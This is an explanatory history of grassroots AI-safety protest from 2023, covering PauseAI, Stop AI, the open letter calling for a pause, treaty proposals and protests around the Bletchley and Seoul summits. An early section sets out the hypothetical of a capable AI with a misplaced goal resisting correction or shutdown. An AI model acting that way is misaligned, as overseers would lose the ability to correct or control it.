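# Grassroots protest for AI safety since 2023: days of action, protests at AI companies and campaigns over broken promises

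## What the protesters fear and what they ask for

Since May 2023, small groups of volunteers have protested against the building of ever more powerful artificial intelligence (AI). They have gathered outside the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, staged same-day demonstrations in many countries, and tried to hold companies to safety promises that no law enforced. The most widespread of these groups is PauseAI, which the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded that month in Utrecht, in the Netherlands. Its *About Us* page lists national chapters from Nigeria to Australia. PauseAI UK is its British branch, while PauseAI US is led separately by Holly Elmore. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group says it spent under $600,000 over three years, across more than 15 countries.

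The protesters target frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for example, can write software, draft contracts and explain blood tests. A program that only looks for tumours on scans is not a frontier model, however good it becomes. Companies train a frontier model by feeding it enormous amounts of data while an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. Few companies can afford the computing this requires. PauseAI's *FAQ* says that almost all existing AI would stay legal under the group's plan, and that the group does not regard current models as a threat to human survival. The group worries that a later model will be one if companies keep going.

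### The argument for danger, and who rejects it

The argument starts with how AI models are trained. Engineers reward outputs that score well rather than writing a model's behaviour line by line, and training reinforces whatever internal tendencies produce high scores. Those tendencies may be the ones the engineers intended, or they may only produce the same behaviour on the training examples. The alignment problem is the task of making a model's tendencies match what its engineers intended.

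A mismatch in a weak system is a nuisance, because people can notice it and retrain the system or switch it off. The protesters fear artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. A system that capable, with a misplaced goal, would have a reason to stop people from correcting it, since it could achieve nothing once switched off, and it might have the skill to do so. If it succeeded, people's survival would depend on the goals of a system they could no longer change.

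How alarming this is depends mostly on how hard one thinks alignment will be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty to halt development, holds that developers are not on track to solve the problem in time, but offers general intuitions rather than a full defence of that view. Surveys do not settle the question either. In figures collected by PauseAI, AI safety researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome, such as extinction, anywhere from 2% to 97%, with an average of 30%. Among AI researchers in general, the mean is about 14% and the median 5%. PauseAI concedes that both groups are self-selected, because people who expect disaster go into safety research and people who expect benefits go into AI. It then compares humanity to passengers on a plane whose engineers expect a 14% chance of a crash, using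 the mean rather than the lower median.

By September 2026 some of the people building these systems were saying similar things. The campaign page for Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. It also quotes Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "we need to slow down". Campaigns choose quotations that suit them, so the page doesn't show how common such views are inside the companies.

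The best-known dissenter is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn about the danger of AI, and Bengio has called for a pause. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, compared the debate to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920", implying that nobody can make a machine safe before anyone knows how to design it. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* quotes the remark and replies that technology can advance in sudden leaps. Another breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 invention behind today's language models, might put AGI within a few months' training time, and rules would then come too late. The two sides disagree more about how much warning people would get than about whether an uncontrollable machine would be bad.

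Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, objects on other grounds, arguing that talk of a science-fiction future distracts from the harm AI causes now. Several groups that joined the protests in 2026 give present harms at least as much weight as future ones. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour unions launched Irreplaceable, an American non-profit, in August 2026. It campaigns on jobs, surveillance and the climate as well as human extinction.

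### The open letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable publicly available language model, in mid-March 2023. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" immediately and "for at least 6 months". They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

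The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, so that any system that followed the protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The signatories also cited OpenAI's recent statement that independent review before training might at some point become important, and replied, "That point is now."

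More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter on 29 March, and the institute's own count later reached 31,810. The signatories included Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Their names did more to put the idea of a pause into the news than the letter's wording, which left gaps. Fortune pointed out that the letter gave no method of verification. The letter also didn't define "more powerful", though the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* suggested using the total computation used in a training run as a stand-in.

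Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Few other companies could have trained anything larger than GPT-4 within six months, so in practice the request applied mainly to OpenAI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI extinction, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt.

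No laboratory paused. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the companies to stop, and blamed a "race to the bottom" in which no executive could risk halting alone. PauseAI built its programme on that diagnosis.

### What PauseAI proposes

PauseAI also calls for a pause, but it relies on governments rather than the goodwill of laboratories, and it sets no end date. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* argues that a pause has to be international because companies and countries gain too much from leading the AI race to give up their place in it.

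In October 2024, PauseAI proposed a treaty that leaders would negotiate at a summit and all members of the United Nations would sign (PauseAI, 2024). The treaty would create an international AI safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Altman and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had also floated the idea of such an agency, as Afina and Lewis (2023) noted in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. Afina and Lewis thought AI and nuclear technology were too different for the same model to work.

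The agency would act at two points in a model's life:

- **Before training.** Developers would need approval for any new training run above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a billion parameters as an example, which is tiny by frontier standards. Above a much higher threshold they could train a general model only if its safety "can be guaranteed".
- **Before deployment.** A company could release a model only after evaluators had ruled out dangerous capabilities. Independent teams would do some of this testing by red-teaming, that is, by deliberately trying to draw out harmful behaviour. PauseAI adds that such tests are not enough on their own.

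To catch secret training runs, the agency would track chips, monitor energy use, inspect data centres and encourage whistleblowers. PauseAI thinks this is workable because the chip supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips for large training runs, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI also argues that the whole industry would stop, even without a treaty, if any one of these three companies stopped supplying.

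PauseAI demands democratic control as well as safety before the pause ends, because it believes no single company or country should control a superintelligence. It accepts that the alignment problem may have no solution, in which case it would never allow the training to resume.

Later versions show that PauseAI had lost faith in summits. PauseAI (2025) observed that three summits had produced nothing legally binding, and asked for a new treaty process that would be fast, involve both the United States and China, and give no single country a veto. In a version from April 2026, PauseAI (2026) would instead let a large enough coalition of countries veto the release of even a safe superhuman system, or object to the values its makers had given it.

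The threshold has been harder to keep up to date. In October 2024 PauseAI still defined it as "more powerful than GPT-4". A model qualified if it had more than 10^12 parameters, used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in training, or had capabilities that its developers could expect to exceed GPT-4's. By then rival companies had caught up with GPT-4 and were passing it. In February 2025 the headline demand became a pause on "the most powerful general AI systems", and the third test became a score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored about 86%, so the threshold stayed roughly the same although the headline demand no longer named GPT-4.

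PauseAI's looser statements have shifted further. An older PauseAI FAQ asks for a ban on systems more powerful than GPT-4, whereas the newer one refers to "more powerful general AI systems" without saying what they are more powerful than. The newer wording suits a slogan because it never goes out of date. The limit would be whatever the best model is when a treaty takes effect. The fixed numbers are stricter because, taken literally, they would stop a company from training even a model weaker than those it already sells, unless it could guarantee the new model's safety.

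The group also does not claim that the numbers mark a safe limit. PauseAI admits in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that it cannot be certain about 10^25, because better algorithms and data can make smaller models more capable. Its most far-reaching proposals follow from this uncertainty. For the long term, it wants governments to consider limits on publishing more efficient training methods, and even on improving computer hardware, in case a dangerous model one day costs only a few thousand dollars to train.

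### Four demands that sound alike

People at the same rally may want quite different things. Their demands are easiest to tell apart by what would have to happen before AI development could start again.

Supporters of a **temporary pause** would lift it once developers can show that more powerful models are safe. PauseAI and its British branch take this position. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes the branch's "primary policy goal" as a global pause under an international agency. The Future of Life Institute moved towards a similar position in 2025 with a second statement, which had more than 134,000 signatures by 2026. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence that would last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

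Stop AI wants a **permanent ban on AGI**, with no such conditions. The Californian group formed in 2024 and favours civil disobedience, meaning open and non-violent law-breaking. Its proposal cites both extinction and mass job loss as reasons for the ban, so proof that AGI was safe would not answer its whole case. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes the goal as a binding international ban. Stop AI and PauseAI therefore both seek an international agreement, though PauseAI wants a pause rather than a permanent ban.

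Supporters of a **legislated freeze** want a national parliament to impose it, and most would accept a lower bar for restarting. Irreplaceable's slogan is "Freeze AI Now". KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes the demand as a pause in which the public and Congress can set guardrails. An invitation to a Massachusetts Institute of Technology workshop, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), describes it as a pause until there is a plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits. A legislature could adopt such a plan long before anyone had solved the alignment problem.

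The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented in September 2026 would, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place, and ban superintelligence permanently. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The summary defines superintelligence to include systems that "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That is close to the usual meaning of AGI, so the ban is closer to Stop AI's demand than the bill's title suggests. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill and that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against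 superintelligence the same month.

**Regulation without a halt** would let development continue under supervision. The British group Pull The Plug wants to end technology companies' "undemocratic control of AI", not switch the machines off. Its *Let People Control AI* asks the government for regulation and democratic oversight. ControlAI, which lobbies lawmakers, has drafted a licensing system for the United States. Developers would need a training licence at 10^25 operations, the same figure PauseAI uses, but those that meet the safety requirements could proceed.

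All four demands are for government action. Starting in September 2025, hunger strikers and their allies made a narrower demand of the AI companies. They asked for a conditional pause pledge, a public promise by a company to stop developing frontier models if its main rivals stop too.

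## The first protests, May to November 2023

Supporters of the open letter of March 2023 had only to sign it. Two months later, the first protesters turned out in London, San Francisco and Brussels, all within five days, to demand a pause.

### The founding of PauseAI

In May 2023 Joep Meindertsma put his job running a Dutch software company on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. He had worried about AI since reading *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far cleverer than people might escape their control. *Could AI lead us to extinction?* (Khatsenkova, 2023) quotes Meindertsma as seeing "a real chance" that someone would invent a superintelligent machine within a couple of months. That did not happen, but the forecast explains his hurry. By mid-June the group had nearly 300 members.

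His most concrete fear concerned zero-day vulnerabilities, security flaws that attackers find before the software's makers have fixed them. He thought that if companies and governments connected AI to power grids or weapons, a superintelligent system that could find such flaws might shut down vital services.

Meindertsma expected no company or country to stop on its own, so he wanted one government to call an international summit and use it to bring about a moratorium. PauseAI later described the summit as its primary goal, a more modest one than the treaty the group proposes today.

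### Three protests in five days

PauseAI's *About Us* page says that the group began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, which took place on 23 May. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) repeats this. But PauseAI's list of its past protests includes two earlier ones, at Google DeepMind in London from 19 to 22 May and at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May.

The list is right, at least about London. The journalist Jeremy Kahn was in the city that week to hear Sam Altman speak. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance*, Kahn (2023) wrote on Wednesday 24 May that protesters from "a group calling itself Pause AI" had begun picketing DeepMind earlier in the week. That fits the session planned for Monday evening, a day before the Brussels protest. PauseAI doesn't explain why it counts from Brussels, but perhaps it does so because local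 volunteers organised the other two protests.

The London organiser was Alistair Stewart, a 27-year-old graduate student in political science and ethics at University College London (UCL). PauseAI (2023) called the event a "first protest" in its plan and hoped for up to 30 people. They would stand on the public pavement outside DeepMind on the Friday and the Monday, talk politely to employees, and perhaps wear costumes. The organisers wanted to pressure the company and, if possible, make the protest weekly. The suggested slogans included "Solve alignment first", "Global AI summit, now" and a demand for a global referendum, which PauseAI noted was more controversial.

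On the weekend in between, Stewart planned to recruit outside a London conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of them already worried about AI, so he would have less persuading to do there than on an ordinary street.

Far fewer than 30 people seem to have come to DeepMind. Two years later, the local newspaper article *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* (Foot, 2025) described the protest as a "two-man demo". The two men were Stewart and Joseph Miller, who later became director of PauseAI UK. According to *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI* (Valentine Jones, 2025), they set up a table and a PauseAI banner, and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies.

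PauseAI's *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023) invited people to OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters for a three-day picket, starting at one o'clock on Saturday 20 May, to call for an international safety summit. The list of past protests confirms the date but gives no turnout.

Five protesters, by Politico's count, gathered in Brussels around midday on Tuesday 23 May, during an event on AI. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, which was building the most powerful models, though Microsoft was not building such models itself. PauseAI (2023) argued that this money drove a race with Google and Anthropic in which every company had a reason to neglect safety, and that Microsoft was well placed to support a pause.

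The main demand, however, was for governments, especially the European Union, to organise a summit on the risks of AI. According to the press release, countries need to meet and agree on a pause together because a single country has reasons not to pause first.

The same press release says that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that superhuman AI will mean the end of humanity. Stewart was more careful the next day, telling Kahn that 48% of experts in a survey saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or other grave threats. If both figures come from the same survey, as seems likely, the press release reduced a broader category of disaster to extinction alone and attributed the respondents' views to AI researchers in general.

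Stewart spoke to Kahn outside Altman's talk at UCL, where about half a dozen young men were holding signs against AGI. One of them used a megaphone to accuse Altman of having a Messiah complex. The queue for the 985-seat hall stretched down most of a city block, and after the talk admirers crowded round Altman for selfies. The protesters wanted a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had solved the alignment problem, but they also talked about jobs, bias and misinformation.

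Stewart said that this group was not affiliated with PauseAI, although it shared many of the same goals. He had organised a protest in PauseAI's name only days before, which suggests how loose these groups still were. PauseAI lists the UCL protest as "not officially PauseAI". On 3 June, PauseAI held its own candlelit vigil outside the United Nations headquarters in New York.

### Did the protests bring about the summit?

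Four days after the vigil, Britain announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety. PauseAI's *Why we need AI Safety Summits* says that the group's primary goal had been to convince one government to do this, and that the announcement came "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest". The page suggests that the protest caused the summit but does not say so outright.

The dates are wrong. The government made its announcement on 7 June, 19 days after the planned start of the DeepMind protest and 15 days after the one in Brussels. Five weeks before the announcement was 3 May, which is earlier than anything on PauseAI's list.

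A shorter gap between the protests and the summit announcement makes the protests a less likely cause. Ministers would have had to notice them, decide to hold a summit and prepare an announcement to coincide with the Prime Minister's visit to Washington, all in less than three weeks.

There are better explanations in the UK government's press release *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It mentions a one-sentence warning, signed by dozens of leading experts the week before and published by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It also mentions the G7 summit in Hiroshima, where the leaders of seven large economies had supported a shared approach to AI, and a meeting in May between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

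Sunak also had commercial reasons. Much of the press release is about Britain as a place to do AI business. It puts the industry's contribution to the economy at £3.7 billion, welcomes new London offices for OpenAI and Anthropic, and quotes the heads of DeepMind and Anthropic praising the summit. A summit on managing AI risk suited these companies far better than a moratorium would have.

The press release does not mention any protest, but this proves little because governments rarely credit protesters. The size and aim of the protests are stronger evidence that they did not prompt the summit. The Brussels protesters had addressed the European Union, which Britain had left. In London, two men had protested with a table outside DeepMind, and about six people had protested outside UCL. The people who could most easily have suggested a summit to the Prime Minister were inside UCL, including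 Altman, who went on to dinner with Sunak that evening.

PauseAI did not take credit for the summit at the time, either. It asked for a summit and soon got one, but it cites no minister or official who connects the two. For now, its claim rests only on the timing, which it gets wrong.

### New demands over the summer

The announcement came on the eve of PauseAI's next protest, which the group had called in Parliament Square on 8 June to demand a summit. In its press release, PauseAI (2023) welcomed Britain's lead and asked Sunak to put a pause at the top of the summit's agenda. One of the prepared quotations still urged Britain to organise a summit. Another warned that autumn might be too late and suggested that Britain and the United States could pause on their own until then.

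On 29 June PauseAI, which now wanted Britain to pause first, called a protest outside the Office for AI, the government unit for AI policy. PauseAI (2023) argued that a national pause would set a precedent and make a global one "far more likely". Five weeks earlier, in Brussels, the group had said it wanted a summit because a national pause would be difficult. The two positions are consistent if one country's pause is enough to persuade the rest, but PauseAI did not explain why other countries would follow Britain rather than overtake it.

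The protesters also complained about the AI safety taskforce that Sunak had just set up with £100 million of funding. Sunak had written that it would "dramatically speed up UK AI capability", while its head, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had published an article in May headlined "We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI". PauseAI thought that one body could not do both.

Elsewhere, the group timed its protests to events in the news. On 16 June it called a protest at the convention centre in Melbourne where Altman was speaking. On 13 and 18 July it protested outside the Foreign Office in London, because the Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, was about to chair the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI. PauseAI (2023) asked the council for a global pause on the largest training runs. The group had also planned a protest at the UN in New York for 18 July, but PauseAI lists it as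 cancelled.

The last protest of the summer took place in The Hague on 11 August. Activists gave speeches, talked to residents and handed out flyers, according to the Campaign for AI Safety, an allied group that publicised PauseAI's events in its newsletter. The campaign also tested which messages persuaded people, commissioned surveys, paid for advertising and answered government consultations. The organisers of the DeepMind protest had used its message tests when collecting slogans.

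### Meta and the release of model weights

Holly Elmore, who now leads PauseAI US, organised the San Francisco protest of 29 September outside Meta's office at 250 Howard Street. PauseAI lists this protest, too, as not officially its own.

Meta was publishing the weights of its language models. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and change it. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private and let people use the model only through its own service. In the press notice, insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), Elmore pointed out that Meta intended to keep publishing weights although other leading laboratories did not.

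The announcement, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)*, gives two reasons why Meta should not publish its models' weights. People who have the weights can remove whatever safety measures Meta built in, and Meta cannot take published weights back, even if a later model turns out to have dangerous abilities. The protesters asked Meta to stop publishing weights and to take responsibility for harm its models caused.

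This demand was narrower than a pause, because Meta could have met it and carried on training. It also fit poorly with the usual division between companies and protesters. Altman had told his London audience that it would be "a real shame" to stop open-source AI, although he conceded that users can strip the safeguards from open models. Elmore's protest opposed open models more strongly than the head of OpenAI did, but a company like OpenAI, which sold access to a closed model, would have lost nothing if Meta had given in.

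The risk of irreversible release also supports PauseAI's call to control AI before training. In its autumn demands, the group argued that a new capability is very difficult to contain once somebody has achieved it. If so, rules that apply only when a company publishes or sells a model would come too late.

### The first international day, 21 October

PauseAI timed its first day of action, with protests in several countries on an agreed date, for eleven days before the British summit. Its own material disagrees about how many countries took part. An early list from the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) included Jerusalem, Brussels, Italy and Germany. In a press release, PauseAI (2023) promised eight countries, still including Israel. The final announcement, *Tomorrow the largest AI Safety protest ever* (2023), has seven places in six countries:

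- San Francisco and Boston in the United States
- London
- The Hague
- Melbourne
- Ottawa, where a group called Align the World was the organiser
- Copenhagen

The last list is the most reliable because the organisers published it the day before, when they would have known which plans had fallen through. It still describes only plans and gives no attendance figures. PauseAI expected the largest protest ever for an AI moratorium "by a wide margin", but the protests that spring had been small.

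The organisers asked lawmakers to forbid companies from building a superintelligence, with restrictions on hardware and training. They asked companies to say publicly that they supported a pause in principle, even if competition kept them from pausing alone. They asked those invited to the summit to put safety ahead of economic growth. The request to companies required very little of them, and it resembled the conditional pause pledge that hunger strikers demanded two years later.

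The London protesters met in Parliament Square. Foot (2023), in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*, interviewed Stewart the day before the protest. Stewart spoke first about job losses, disinformation and the use of AI in criminal sentencing, then about government surveillance, and last about human extinction. He had become more afraid of the technology since the spring, but was "slightly more optimistic about the politicians" because the British government seemed to take the matter more seriously than others. He thought the protesters' job was to keep saying that this was not enough.

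Opinion polls gave the organisers some encouragement. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported a survey by ControlAI and the polling company YouGov in which 60% of the British public supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. In the same newsletter, it asked readers to sign a British petition for a worldwide moratorium, which had 48 signatures. Agreeing with a pollster takes less conviction than seeking out a petition, and the petition may have been new, but the contrast suggests that little of this support was organised. By then the campaign had a few billboards in London, and ControlAI was advertising there on a larger scale.

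### Bletchley Park

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London. According to the UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* (2023), its purpose was to build consensus on rapid international action for safety at the frontier of AI. Only about 100 people were invited.

PauseAI protested outside the Bletchley summit on its first day. *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…* (Rowley, 2023) describes rain, high metal fences, and police on foot, bicycles and horses. The placards read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer". A protester named Kabir Kumar said he wanted his eight-year-old sister to live to be an adult, and did not think the world was on track for that. A passing resident was more worried about work, and said the town had little of it even before AI. Elon Musk, who had signed the March letter,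 was among the summit's guests.

The protesters wanted an immediate and indefinite pause on frontier AI research and development, whereas the March letter had proposed six months. They already knew the summit would not produce one. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, had said that a pause "now would be premature" and that he expected no "hard controls".

Much of this disagreement was about how much time remained before AGI. PauseAI (2023) complained that the government's safety paper assumed many years of preparation, relying on estimates made before ChatGPT. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date of the first AGI had moved from 2047 to 2026 in 18 months. A forecast that shifts by two decades so quickly is a poor guide to the actual date, and it depends on how the question defines AGI. It is a better argument against confidence that there is plenty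 of time, which is how Meindertsma used it. He was glad that Britain was leading on AI safety but saw too little urgency, and wanted politicians to "err on the side of caution".

All 28 countries at the summit signed the Bletchley Declaration, acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The risks they named included "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which was close to the protesters' central fear. The encyclopedia entry *AI Safety Summit 2023* summarises the declaration's two aims as identifying shared safety risks and building policies in each country to suit them. The declaration was not binding on governments and included no request that companies stop developing AI.

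Opinions of the result depended on what people had hoped for. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the summit had moved the world forward on AI safety, "for all the carping". Meindertsma regarded the declaration as a small first step, because he wanted binding international treaties. He had wanted a summit to start negotiations on a pause, which the British summit did not do.

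To show that such treaties are possible, he cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the international ban on blinding laser weapons. PauseAI's page on summits also lists the Stockholm Convention of 2001, which led countries to ban or severely restrict long-lasting poisons such as DDT and dioxins.

The laser ban is the closest parallel, since governments agreed on it in 1995, before armies had used blinding lasers in war. PauseAI likewise wants governments to act before anyone builds superintelligence. But armies could easily do without blinding lasers. The two environmental treaties covered products with commercial value, so they are better evidence that countries will accept economic losses. However, scientists could already measure the damage from those products when countries signed the treaties, while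 in 2023 nobody could measure the harm from superintelligence.

The governments at Bletchley agreed to meet again, first in Seoul and then in Paris, and PauseAI planned its next international protests around those meetings.

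## Days of action before the Seoul and Paris summits, February 2024 to February 2025

Three months after the Bletchley summit, protesters returned to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco because the company had dropped a rule. PauseAI then held days of action before the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the Paris summit in February 2025. The network spread to more countries, but the crowds stayed small, and governments moved further from what the protesters wanted.

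### OpenAI and the Pentagon, February 2024

OpenAI's usage policy once barred customers from using its models for "military and warfare". According to PauseAI (2024), the company deleted those words without an announcement on 10 January 2024, and a week later TIME reported that OpenAI was taking on the Pentagon as a client. The work reportedly concerned cybersecurity (The Decoder, *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office*).

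PauseAI and a group called No AGI planned a joint protest outside OpenAI's office for Monday 12 February 2024. They demanded that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon and refuse all military clients. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* reports that dozens of people took part. The protesters stood outside in the evening, as employees were leaving, and pleaded with the engineers to quit.

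Holly Elmore, who led the protest for PauseAI, had a wider complaint about OpenAI's promises. She told VentureBeat that Sam Altman had boasted in June 2023 that the board could fire him, but was back as chief executive within days when it tried that November. Now, she said, the company had changed its usage policy just as easily. Elmore saw no point in policies that didn't restrict OpenAI, and wanted outside regulation. The protest's demand was much narrower than a pause, since OpenAI could have given up its Pentagon work and carried on building AGI. But in later campaigns against AI companies, PauseAI again argued, as Elmore had, that a company's promises mean little if it can change them at will.

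Sam Kirchner, the founder of No AGI, opposed building AGI even if engineers could make it safe. He feared what he called the "psychological threat" that if machines did everything, people would lose their jobs and, with them, much of the meaning in their lives. He suggested that researchers instead work on whole brain emulation, copying a human brain in software, though a copied brain could presumably take people's jobs too. PauseAI would accept a safe AGI, but the joint event page included Kirchner's argument. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The organisers, who misquoted "most" as "all", replied that many people value their work and do not want an AGI to do it for them.

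Kirchner's connection with PauseAI was later disputed. In 2024 he and Guido Reichstadter launched Stop AI. In November 2025, after callers told police that Kirchner had threatened violence at OpenAI's offices, PauseAI added a note to its old event page stating that he "has never been a member, volunteer, or leader within PauseAI". Fortune, however, reported that both founders had been involved in PauseAI, and quoted Elmore as saying, "I kicked them out." The two accounts may refer to different organisations, since Elmore runs PauseAI US separately. Still, Elmore's statement suggests that Kirchner had once belonged, and by November 2025 PauseAI had an obvious reason to distance itself from him.

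The protest drew a lot of press for its size. PauseAI lists five articles about it, some with headlines in which protesters "swarm" or "surround" OpenAI's office. The Decoder relied on VentureBeat's reporting and used a picture that, according to its caption, did not show the demonstration.

### Thirteen countries on 13 May 2024

The second summit was due to open in Seoul on 21 May. PauseAI said some ministers were not planning to attend, and it called protests for 13 May to persuade them to go and to start negotiating a treaty. PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* describes the treaty it wanted as an agreement between states to pause AI development until people understand the risks better.

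Gordon (2024) reported in TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* that protests took place in 13 countries, including the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) reported protests in 14 cities, including New York, London, Sydney and São Paulo. The counts can both be right, because the United States had protests in two cities, New York and San Francisco, and each of the other 12 countries would have had one.

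In London, Gordon found about 20 people outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry responsible for AI. They chanted "stop the race, it's not safe" and "whose future? our future". Anthony Bailey held a sign comparing the human race to Russian roulette. He accepted that AI could bring benefits, but thought the systems people could most easily lose control of were also the most profitable. He therefore expected companies to build them unless somebody convinced them of the danger.

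About a dozen people protested outside OpenAI in San Francisco that morning, according to the public broadcaster KQED. One sign read "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience", and another "When in doubt, pause". Liron Shapira, a PauseAI spokesperson, said that companies were only "a few more steps of progress" away from AI that exceeds human intelligence, and that nobody knows how to control such AI. OpenAI did not reply to KQED's request for comment.

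On the Monday of the protest, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a faster version of GPT-4 with new audio and video abilities, including reading a person's mood from their face. PauseAI was asking for a halt to models more powerful than GPT-4, and DailyAI described GPT-4o as one. The timing may have helped the protesters, since a dozen people with signs might not have made the news otherwise. KQED covered the launch and the protest in a single article and put both in the headline.

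Fewer people protested in San Francisco than in February, when dozens had come to the same company's headquarters. This may be because the May protest was on a working morning and had no fresh grievance like the Pentagon contract. Neither TIME nor DailyAI gave a worldwide total. If London and San Francisco were typical, about 200 people protested across the 14 cities. The true number may well be lower, because London and San Francisco have many AI companies and PauseAI had been organising in both for a year.

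The demands had changed little since October 2023. An early draft of PauseAI's event page (2024) repeats that month's requests to lawmakers, companies and summit guests almost exactly.

PauseAI also wanted the summit's main goal to be creating an international agency modelled on the IAEA. It said on social media that AGI "is not inevitable", because building it takes large numbers of highly paid engineers and an unrestricted supply of the most complex hardware. If so, governments have many ways to stop it, though a government that stops development alone could worry that its engineers might move abroad.

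In a statement, Meindertsma told "the 22 people inside that room in Seoul" that only they had the power to stop the race. Twenty protesters in London were unlikely to sway a minister by their numbers, so the plan depended on journalists to spread the message.

### How volunteers run a day of action

PauseAI has published its method for organising days of action. Its central organisers set a date, usually just before a summit, and put up a web page with the reasons, the demands and a list of cities. Anyone who wants to add a city can ask for help on the group's Discord server, an online chat forum. Local organisers do most of the work. In its guide to organising a protest, PauseAI tells them that "the most important thing is to just do it!" and that even a protest by one person can have a big impact if the media notice it.

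The guide leads a beginner through the preparations:

1. **Place and demand.** Choose somewhere that suits the message, such as a ministry or a company's headquarters, and decide exactly what to ask for.
2. **Sign-up page.** Create an event on Luma, an invitation website, or a similar service, so that people who register can receive updates.
3. **Two weeks before.** Share the event on social media, and do so again on the last day.
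4. **One week before.** Hand out flyers near the site at the same hour as the protest, because people who pass at that time may do so every week.
5. **One or two days before.** Send journalists a press release and offer interviews.
6. **On the day.** Start with chants or "ridiculous dances" to raise the energy, talk to passers-by, and have somebody film.
7. **Afterwards.** Go for drinks, collect everyone's pictures and post the best ones with a link to the web page.

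Much of the advice is about how the event will look to people who were not there. Signs should have large letters, a little orange (PauseAI's colour) and no swear words, which newspapers often won't print. Photographers should crop closely to "make it feel more crowded". A good video lasts 30 seconds. The advice is sensible for a group that can bring out only a dozen people, but close cropping makes PauseAI's own photographs poor evidence of turnout.

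The guide suggests that local organisers save time by copying an earlier event page. The draft page for May 2024 was probably copied from the one for the previous international day, 21 October 2023, demands included. It describes 13 May as a Saturday, although it was a Monday, and 21 October was a Saturday. Copying makes a new protest easy to launch and keeps the message the same everywhere. It may also be why PauseAI put much the same demands to two summits with different formats and hosts.

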